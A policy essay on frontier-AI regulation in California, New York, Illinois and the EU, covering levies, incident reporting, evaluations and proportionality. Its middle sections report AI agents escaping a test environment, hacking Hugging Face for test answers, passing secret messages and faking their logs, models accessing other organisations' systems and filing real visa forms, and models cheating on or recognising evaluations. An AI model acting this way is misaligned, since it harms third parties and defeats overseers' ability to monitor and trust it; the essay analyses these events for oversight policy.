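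A better answer uses Nozick's own view of risk. His main target in the passage on forced labour was redistribution, taking money from some people to benefit others. He also thought that people who violate others' rights owe compensation, and that a community might prohibit some risky activities if it compensated the people disadvantaged by the ban. A charge for monitoring a danger that the payer creates is much closer to these measures than to redistribution. Nozick could still object that the levy charges careful developers as well as careless ones, before any of them has harmed anyone, and he would surely object to making developers pay for universities' computers.

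His comparison also makes it hard to accept a costly evaluation duty while rejecting a modest levy. If money and hours are morally alike, a company that must spend $5 million of its engineers' time on tests loses more than one that must pay a $4 million levy. The levy may also be less intrusive, because the company can keep its engineers on whatever work it likes.

### A regulator that depends on the companies it regulates

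An office funded by developers might be reluctant to upset them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks in the United States, was funded by the banks' fees. Washington Mutual, the largest bank it oversaw, provided more than a tenth of its income. Banks could also choose between regulators by changing their type of charter, and the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the regulator two years later.

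New York's office will probably have so few payers that each provides a larger share of the money than Washington Mutual did. If five companies paid equally, each would provide 20%. But a developer can't choose another regulator without giving up its business in New York, and if it left, the others would have to cover its share. The office would lose income only if so many companies left that the rest could not reasonably pay.

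The legislature also decides how much the office may spend. Hochul asked for $21.2 million for DIGIT, and legislators approved less than half of that, according to the New York State Senate. This is some evidence against the worry that a regulator will keep growing because companies pay for it. Funding the office from general taxes would not make it independent either, since it would rely entirely on legislators, whom the same companies can lobby. Companies should not negotiate the budget directly with the office or be able to withhold payment while it investigates them.

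### Paying for benefits that go to the public

Developers can also object that the public gets most of the benefit from AI oversight and should therefore pay for it. They already pay general taxes, and they might ask why they owe a second contribution for public safety when a bakery does not.

The reply, as with incident reports, is that the bakery did not create the danger. If taxpayers paid, the price of frontier models would leave out part of the cost of making them safe. A levy lets companies pass that cost on to the people who use their models.

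This argument justifies charging frontier developers for a cost only if the cost would disappear, or nearly disappear, without them. The costs of keeping a database of incident reports and employing staff to read them clearly meet this test. The cost of public evaluation capacity meets it when officials test the payers' models, but not when they check whether a hospital has installed a chatbot properly. The cost of a general research computer does not meet it, even if some of the researchers study AI safety. A state may have excellent reasons to buy one, and *Consumers' Research* suggests that Congress could make an industry pay for something similar, but funding it from general taxation is fairer.

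## What reporting and evaluation duties have revealed

California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but it has not published how many reports it has received. Its first yearly summary is due in 2027. The European Commission has not published a total either, though at least one company has filed a report with it. Almost everything the public knows about AI models that misbehaved in 2026 came from other sources.

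This record is awkward for laws meant to inform. The year's most serious known incident is a good test of whether they do.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI (2026) describes an incident in the summer of 2026, when it was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. The models found a previously unknown flaw in connected software and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

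Hugging Face made the incident public first, announcing on 16 July that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to the police, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. On 21 July, OpenAI identified the models as its own and wrote that its security team had also noticed the activity.

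The fullest outside account came in late August from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate. According to a summary by the local news site Mission Local, they found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

### Why California did not require a report

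On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Nobody was hurt, so the only part of the definition that could apply was the clause on models that deceive their developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each part of it open to dispute. It was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had used every means available to solve the task. The exemption for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The hardest requirement to satisfy was that the deception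 demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths.

METR's findings, which came out about two weeks after Snow spoke, make the first part easier to satisfy, since an agent that fakes its logs is surely deceiving someone. The last part is still open to argument, but hundreds of agents that jointly attack a company and hide what they did seem like decent evidence of increased risk. The hypothetical model that falsified its logs was reportable because its developer's engineers agreed about what that meant. In a real case people may disagree, and a company that is unsure can choose not to report.

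Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is not a neutral judge, but OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, also asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

The state has since sought the details by other means. The Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain far more information from a company than SB 53's short form, but an official must know about an incident before he can send one.

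### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but it did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September). In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems case and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information on RubyGems, and that it could not confirm the rest.

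Lawyers disagree about whether even the Hugging Face attack was reportable. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules. DIGITAL SME, a trade body for smaller technology companies, answers that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had to report serious incidents. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) notes that nobody is sure how that applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

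DIGITAL SME's argument seems right for this incident, but it depends on one of the models happening to be a product. If the research prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better case for saying nothing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, similarly conclude that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

The EU at least had a way to follow up. By mid-October, after finding the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information on their security, external evaluation and monitoring (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). The companies' answers are not public.

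### Incidents that other developers found

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. Models from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and one Anthropic model had accessed three of them.

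The 20 visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October began when the company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted it, incomplete, in May and again in August. Hoefer reports that the State Department processed none of the applications and said that its systems had not been compromised.

The visa applications did almost no harm, but they show how a model can cause trouble without hacking anything or hiding what it does. While following an instruction, the model met an obstacle and worked around it, much as OpenAI's models did on a larger scale. An investigator with both cases could look for a common cause in how developers train models to finish tasks.

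| Incident | Who made it public | Official report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use a German website (May) | Reuters | None to the EU; SB 53 did not cover it |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems (May) | Independent researchers | None to the EU by 18 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Reported to the EU; not required in California |
| Anthropic model enters three organisations' systems (summer) | Anthropic | SB 53 did not cover it |
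| Anthropic model files visa applications (May and August) | Anthropic | Anthropic told the US government |

### Whether the definitions or the idea failed

Supporters of reporting duties can reply that nobody has properly tried them. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and California's, SB 53, has been for less than a year. Before passing SB 53, legislators also narrowed some of its incident categories to events that result in harm. Arnold and Llerena add that its deception clause requires a report only if a model deceived someone and the risk has grown, although a developer often cannot tell whether either is true until somebody investigates.

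This is a good reply about California's silence on Hugging Face, but it can't explain the whole record. Companies also fail to notice incidents. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, and a wider definition would not have made it report sooner. Some companies may also be ignoring the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

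These explanations call for different remedies. If the definition is too narrow, a legislature can widen it. If companies aren't looking for incidents, it has to require better monitoring, and if they are hiding them, it needs inspectors. California's first summary may not show which problem the state has, because a total of zero could mean either that there were no reportable incidents or that companies didn't report them.

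The evidence on voluntary disclosure is mixed. In its favour, OpenAI let in outside investigators, and Anthropic told the government about visa applications that others might never have traced to it. But OpenAI spoke about Hugging Face only after the victim had gone public, and outsiders revealed the incidents at RubyGems and the German website. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most also attract the most scrutiny, which gives the others a reason to say less.

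### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 GovAI published a diagnosis written by Zaheed Kara. Its complaint is that the present rules do not reliably get incidents reported, have somebody independent investigate them, or turn the findings into safer practice at other companies. It recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
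3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry

The case for reporting near misses is mostly arithmetic. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one escape in 50 ends in serious harm. If the law requires reports of all escapes, regulators will receive on average 50 times as many reports as they would if it covered only serious harm, and most will describe escapes that hurt no one seriously. Those reports may also show that the same faulty setting caused 30 of every 50 escapes. The drawback is a lot of paperwork about events that caused no serious harm. Arnold and Llerena would limit it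 by letting companies report less urgent events periodically, and by asking for only a brief notice while engineers are still dealing with the problem.

The second recommendation matters because developers tend to use their most capable models themselves before anyone else does, sometimes with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's prototype would never have reached a customer. Even some ambitious proposals overlook this internal use. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for treating frontier AI as seriously as nuclear power and aviation, but it would require reports only after deployment. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what they learn from developers' assessments of internal use, so a warning could go no further than the state office that receives it.

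The METR and Redwood investigation shows why independence matters. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and response had worked. They could describe what the agents did, but the public still does not know what the company knew in May or whether it could have prevented the attack. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the investigators in, but an investigator with legal powers would not have needed to negotiate.

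The two recommendations on attribution and data may be just as important as the others. For five days Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. The agents also faked parts of their logs, and requiring a company to keep logs achieves little if an agent can rewrite them. According to Hoefer, the voluntary federal guidance of October already recommends tamper-resistant logs.

### Reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

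Other industries have required or encouraged incident reports for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine reporting systems in the United States, covering nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It classifies them by features such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity and what happens after a report is made.

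Wei and Heim's most useful finding for legislators is that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold people responsible for them. The two aims need different designs, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, and a regulator that promises never to punish anyone can't hold a careless company to account. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems.

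American aviation has roughly this arrangement. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports of close calls to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days, but this does not cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone, and federal law keeps its findings on causes out of lawsuits for damages.

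A crash helped create aviation's confidential reporting system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. United's case closely resembles that of an AI developer that fixes its own monitoring and tells nobody.

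The best figure in Wei and Heim's study also comes from aviation, where Dolbeer estimated in 2015 that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. AI has nothing comparable. Hugging Face, which knew about the attack before anyone else outside OpenAI, could report it to the police but had no AI safety office to call.

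Medicine has done much worse. Drug companies must report serious reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration, but American doctors mostly report voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from several countries in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. One likely reason is that drug reactions are harder to recognise than bird strikes, since a bird leaves a dent in the aircraft but a patient's headache could have a dozen causes. AI incidents will be about as easy to recognise as bird strikes if developers keep reliable logs that identify their agents. Without those logs, the victim may see only a crashed server and not know that an AI agent was involved.

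These figures measure how many reports arrive, not how many lives they save. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better engines, radar and training contributed to that as well as the reporting system. Aviation also had standard definitions and experienced accident investigators. Matias and Zhang warn that AI has no agreed standards for reporting or analysing incidents. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, had already complained that the United States had no concerted effort to collect and study AI incidents. Wei and Heim describe their remedy as one reporting standard shared by government, industry and non-profits.

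In cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and private experts, began work in 2022 as a rough equivalent of the aviation board. It had no power to compel evidence, but in a 2024 report it bluntly concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese hack of its email service. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. The board was created by executive order, so ending its work did not require a vote in Congress. The White House's AI task force could disappear just as quickly, and any incident-reporting system it designs might end with it.

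### What a safety evaluation can establish

If a model completes a dangerous task in a fair test, it can do that task, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure proves much less, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't do a dangerous task. If it fails in 300 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Both figures hold only if the attempts resemble what real users will try.

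Models can also cheat. METR reported in 2026 that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks" (quoted in Arnold and Llerena). One model that was supposed to update a web application instead produced a screenshot of a fake version, which a careless tester would have recorded as a success. OpenAI's models were also trying to cheat when they attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

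A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than it otherwise would. Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. They gave models transcripts of both and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, gave the test the higher probability in about 83% of random pairings of a test with an ordinary transcript, compared with 92% for humans. Newer models are probably better at it. The experiment did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test, but it weakens any claim that a model is safe because it behaved well in one. Matias and Zhang argue that training by trial and error can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable method to minimise this problem.

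Tests of ability have a better record than this might suggest. Before the attack, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations, which gave some warning of what happened in July. OpenAI concluded from the incident that these abilities carry over to the real world.

So there is a fairly good case for making developers test for dangerous abilities and disclose what they find, including how many attempts they made, which safeguards they switched off and whether the model cheated. The case for treating a good result as proof of safety is much weaker. A rule that lets a company release any model that passes would rely on evaluations to show that a model is safe, which is the purpose they serve worst.

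Reading a model's written reasoning can help testers find out why it did something, but Küsters doubts it offers much practical protection. Raising an alarm in time across millions of transcripts is much harder than spotting a bad plan in one.

Testing can also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A law that makes developers run more tests with safeguards switched off will create more chances for the same accident unless it also requires them to contain the models they test. None of the three American state laws sets a containment standard of its own.

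## Testing whether the burden is proportionate

A duty can be lawful, fair and reasonably useful, yet impose a burden that outweighs its benefits. Under the proportionality test, European courts ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, helps achieve it, is no more burdensome than necessary, and does enough good to justify the burden. American judges ask similar questions about laws that compel speech, but seldom about ordinary business rules. These questions are still a good way to judge the American state laws, even if no court would phrase them this way.

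### The test in EU law

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is unusual in recognising "the freedom to conduct a business" as a right, which it does in Article 16. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 16* traces this freedom to Court of Justice rulings from the 1970s onwards on economic activity and freedom of contract. Under Article 52(1), a limit on any Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the "essence" of the right, be necessary, and "genuinely meet objectives of general interest" or protect other people's rights.

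Pļaviņa-Mika's study of the EU Court of Justice's 2024 judgments, *Uzņēmējdarbības brīvības kodols un perifērija Eiropas Savienības Tiesas 2024. gada praksē*, finds that the judges check that the essence of the freedom to conduct a business is intact before they weigh anything. Lenaerts, a judge of that Court, also treats the essence separately from proportionality in *Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2012). A law that abolished a legitimate business might fail this check, whatever its benefits. A duty to file a report leaves the essence intact, so it must next be tested against the four steps of proportionality.

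| Step | Question | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | What harm does the state want to prevent? | The statute, and incidents that have already happened |
| Suitability | Does the duty help to prevent it? | Results from this duty or a similar one |
| Necessity | Would a milder measure work as well? | What companies did under the milder measure |
| Balance | Is the benefit worth the burden? | Costs, and the size and likelihood of the harm |

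Eurac Research's *The 16th of all EU-r rights* introduces Article 16 with a shopkeeper who has to print the price on every pack of chicken as well as on the shelf. The supermarket chain Lidl challenged that rule before the Court of Justice and lost in 2016. The Court accepted that the labels limited Lidl's freedom but considered them a proportionate way to inform customers.

A 2013 case about sheep is a closer analogy for AI regulation. A German farmer named Schaible objected to EU rules that required him to tag his animals electronically and keep a register of them. He had to pay for this every year, even though an epidemic might never reach his farm. The Court upheld the rules because they help officials trace animals quickly when a disease such as foot-and-mouth breaks out. The rules also let countries with few sheep make electronic tags optional.

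The Court gives EU legislators wide discretion on technical subjects, and usually strikes a measure down only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". A provider that challenged Article 55 of the AI Act as a whole would therefore probably lose. It would have a better chance of challenging a particular demand for documents that went far beyond what the Commission needed.

### What the duties cost

The fiscal sections of two legislative analyses of California's SB 53 estimate the state's costs but not what developers would pay. One, by the Assembly Appropriations Committee, reports that in August 2025 the state Justice Department expected the bill to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and then $2 million a year, mostly for eight staff. The other, a later Senate analysis, repeats these figures, although legislators had by then moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. The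 bill's sponsors, who wanted it to pass, told senators that the burden on large companies was minimal compared with what those companies already did voluntarily.

Estimates for similar duties give a rough idea of the scale:

- **Incident reports.** In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA estimated that a proposed rule with a 72-hour deadline for reporting cyberattacks would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years. It expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organisations, which makes roughly $400 a year each. Most of them would never have an attack to report.
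- **Audits.** In 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance executives, surveyed 217 American companies on the first year of new rules about their financial controls. Companies with average revenue of about $5 billion had spent $4.4 million each. The Securities and Exchange Commission had predicted $91,000, without the outside auditors' fees.
- **Product checks.** The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission's draft did not yet include duties for frontier models.
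- **Running tests.** In 2025 a Princeton-led team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs of AI agents, or less than $2 a run.

The last figure is low because it excludes most of the labor cost. Running a finished test is cheap, but it is expensive to pay biologists to design one and engineers to get the best performance out of a model. An outside evaluation of dangerous abilities could plausibly cost from tens of thousands of dollars to several million.

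At the 2005 price, an audit would cost 0.9% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that Illinois's audit rule can cover. For OpenAI, which had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, it would cost about 0.03%. The financial survey also shows that official predictions can be badly wrong, since the regulator's was off by a factor of almost 50, though auditors' fees account for part of the gap.

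The catastrophes these laws address would cost far more than the audits. SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so 50 deaths come to about $650 million. A catastrophe at either threshold would therefore cost the same as 150 to 230 of those audits.

### A confidential report within 72 hours

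The aim is easy to accept. Suitability is less certain because California's duty did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, though mostly because of a narrow definition that a legislature could change.

Voluntary reporting is the obvious milder measure. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. Mackenzie Arnold of the research group LawAI told a panel that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Herbosch notes, for example, that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal, so nobody outside the company and the EU's AI Office knows. A voluntary system is most likely to miss incidents that embarrass a company and that no outsider has traced to it.

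A longer deadline would also be milder. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly's privacy committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that even 15 days might be too short, because a company may not know all the facts by then. This is a good argument against demanding a full account within 72 hours, but a first notice can leave questions open. The shorter deadline is worth having when an agent may still be active or when other companies have the same flaw.

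Over-reporting is a more serious worry. If staying silent risks a $1 million penalty and a needless report risks none, a lawyer will tell the company to report everything. The engineers who understand the problem then have to explain it to lawyers when they should be containing it. Even Arnold and Llerena, who support reporting, want only a brief notice while the problem is being contained.

Vague definitions add to the burden. The Institute for Security and Technology says that four years after Congress passed the law behind CISA's rule, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. But the workload looks manageable for a handful of developers. If five companies filed a total of 200 reports a year and each report took an official four hours, the work would take 800 hours, less than half of one person's working year. With ten times as many reports, the office would need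 four or five people.

So far regulators seem to be getting too few reports. A requirement to file a short, confidential notice about a clearly defined event passes every step of the proportionality test without much trouble.

### A yearly independent audit

An audit like the one in Illinois checks a company against its own safety framework. The burden therefore falls most heavily on the companies that promised most, and a company can make its audits easier by promising less. That weakens the case that such audits are suitable, unless someone other than the company sets minimum standards for the framework.

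The standard milder alternative is to hold companies liable after harm occurs. A careful company then pays nothing until something goes wrong, and a court can judge the actual facts rather than predicted risks. This may be enough for ordinary damage, but Kierans and colleagues use nuclear power to show that it fails when an accident could cost more than the whole industry can pay. American law caps nuclear operators' liability at the insurance available to the industry, but the damage from an accident can exceed that cap.

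If a developer is worth $20 billion and its model could cause $100 billion in damage, the company can lose at most $20 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a reason to spend only about a fifth of what the danger warrants. Courts also impose liability only after the harm has happened, which is too late for anyone who died.

Gabriel Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of auditors whom developers choose themselves. This seems better, because an insurer would have a strong reason to look carefully when its own capital is at risk, whereas an auditor depends on the client for next year's fee. But insurers limit what they will pay, so they would care less about losses above that limit, including those from the catastrophes these laws are about.

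Another milder option is to audit less often. A state could pick two of five developers at random each year, which would cut the total cost by 60%. Every developer would still have to be ready for an audit, but problems at the three not picked could go unnoticed for a year or more. That might be too long for developers that release a new model every few months.

If there are too few competent auditors, companies will pay high prices for superficial work. The yearly audit that California dropped from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, because the Assembly's privacy committee wanted to give the new auditing profession time to grow. I think a yearly audit is defensible for the largest developers, but it is a close case because random audits or insurance might achieve nearly as much for less.

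### A public risk assessment

The milder measure here is a confidential assessment with a safe harbour for candid statements. Companies would probably write more candidly if competitors, plaintiffs and hackers could not read the assessment. The three trade groups asked California to exempt trade secrets and security details altogether, so that companies would not have to justify each redaction. They also warned that criminals and foreign governments would try to steal whatever the state collected.

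If an assessment were confidential, outsiders could not check it. A state office with a few staff may not notice that a biology test was too easy, but a university researcher who reads the method might. Customers would also have to rely on the company's advertising. Bommasani and colleagues sensibly suggested that companies can publish general information about risks, but should first give details of a specific weakness to the people who can fix it. The trade groups quote this suggestion in support of their own position.

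California's law, SB 53, follows this division fairly closely, with public summaries for released models and confidential ones for models used internally. A duty to publish test results and methods is proportionate on these terms, but a duty to publish everything would not be. The narrower duty could still become an empty routine, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 should be judged by whether its reports reveal useful patterns or turn into formal checklists.

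### Small firms, overlapping laws and paperwork fines

Some scholars who usually distrust regulation accept such duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

His colleague Howell (2026) is more sceptical. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters just as much, and that developers cannot and should not manage it alone. This argument is strong when a hospital installs a chatbot badly, but weaker when an agent escapes during testing, because no hospital or bank is involved yet.

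The cost to small firms is the most familiar objection, and evidence from financial audits supports it. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents. Anthropic made the same point about small firms in its letter supporting SB 53. California raised the revenue threshold for the bill's heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in the legislature.

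The trade groups made the opposite complaint, that the bill let small developers off although a small developer can build a dangerous model. This dispute may affect few companies. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on a draft federal bill with similar tiers, observes that basically every company is either "large" or not covered at all. Companies with little revenue can rarely afford to train a model of this size.

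Overlap among state laws is a reasonable objection, because each law might pass the test alone while the total burden fails it. Reason Foundation worries about what happens if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* presents a federal law as a way to reduce compliance costs. Duplicate reporting may also fail the necessity step, because a fourth state that wants the same facts about the same incident could ask California for a copy of the report. It would need a special reason to require its own form.

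The trade groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and wanted 60 days to correct violations. But $1 million is the maximum, the amount depends on how serious the violation is, and SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A correction period would still be fair for a missing web address, but it would be a mistake for incident reports, because a company could hide an incident and report it only after the state found out.

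### Thresholds as a substitute for judgment

Legislators try to keep these laws proportionate mainly by limiting who must obey them. A good threshold is simple to apply, lets a company know before training whether it will be covered, and lets outsiders check whether it is. An early version of SB 53 required officials to consider all three criteria when they updated the definitions. Computing power does well on these criteria, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

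The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a legal definition that is too broad imposes unnecessary rules on relatively benign models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 thought that a fixed threshold would eventually catch routine development while missing smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training.

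A capable model can fall below the legal thresholds for training compute. California's own committee analysis listed R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, among its examples of modern frontier models. But by outside estimates, DeepSeek trained R1's base model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold and also below the EU's. Matias and Zhang add that University of Toronto researchers have shown that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading computer worm.

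As computing gets cheaper, a compute threshold will more often cover harmless models. If training a model at the threshold cost $100 million today and the price halved every year, it would cost about $3 million in five years. A university could then exceed the threshold with a harmless translation model. It would owe incident reports and a short transparency report, which is tolerable, but the threshold would no longer distinguish frontier models from others.

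Bommasani and colleagues cautioned that a revenue threshold could miss a small company with a risky model and catch a huge company from another industry that was only experimenting. New York's legislature at first preferred a third measure, $100 million spent on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Computing spending tracks a company's ambitions better than sales do, but efficient developers would still fall below the threshold.

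The EU's AI Office may exempt a model above its threshold or cover one below it, as METR (2026) explains, whereas California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. The EU's approach is more accurate, but California's is easier for a company to predict.

Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful systems instead of individual models, as American law often does in finance and insurance. This approach suits audits, monitoring and whistleblower protection, which concern how a company is run, but it is less suited to model testing because a large company may have one dangerous model and 20 that pose little risk.

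Regulating a harmless model wastes some money, while failing to regulate a dangerous one could be a disaster. A state should therefore set a low threshold for cheap duties, such as incident reports, and a higher one for audits.

### A known cost and a disputed catastrophe

Weighing a duty's cost against its benefit is the hardest step, because a developer can document its expenses but nobody can show how likely a catastrophe is. A duty is worthwhile if its annual cost is less than the annual chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the share of that risk the duty removes and by the damage the catastrophe would cause.

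In an invented example, a catastrophe would do $100 billion in damage, and each duty would remove 2% of the risk. For five developers together, incident reports would cost $1 million a year, public risk assessments $5 million and audits $20 million.

| Annual chance of catastrophe | Expected saving per duty | Incident reports | Risk assessments | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.2 million | Not worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |
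| 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | Worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| 1 in 200 | $10 million | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 1 in 50 | $40 million | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |

People who disagree only about the first column will therefore disagree about the law. The size of the harm matters just as much. If the damage were only $1 billion, the minimum that the laws name, even incident reports would save just $0.4 million at one in 50, too little to justify them. The case for the heavier duties depends on disasters far larger than that minimum.

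Even someone who dismisses the risk of AI catastrophe could support incident reports. If the reports also prevented one ordinary $10 million hack every five years, they would save $2 million a year, which is twice their cost.

For the other duties, one could average the experts' estimates. Suppose one expert puts the risk at one in 50, another puts it at one in 5,000, and an official trusts them equally. The expected saving from audits is the average of $40 million and $0.4 million, or $20.2 million, so audits are just worth their cost. But nearly all of that saving comes from the first expert's estimate. Whoever fears the worst more or less decides the policy, and anyone can make a duty look worthwhile by positing a bigger disaster.

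In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a drug company challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. Officials feared the antibiotic would breed resistant bacteria in people. The EU court upheld the ban although the science was incomplete, but it said that officials need a scientific assessment that makes the danger plausible and may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Evidence of AI agents hacking real companies and faking their logs probably meets that standard for cyberattacks and loss of control. The evidence on biological weapons is more contested.

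Insurers might help estimate the size of the loss. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would improve estimates of the damage from a given attack, but not of its likelihood.

It also makes sense to pay for information before paying for anything expensive. If the official with two experts learned that the first was right, she would require audits and gain $20 million a year. If she learned that the second was right, she would skip them and lose nothing. She would gain $10 million a year on average by knowing the answer first, compared with $0.2 million by requiring audits without knowing it. Incident reports that cost $1 million would be well worth the money if she learned from them even a fifth of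 what she needs to know.

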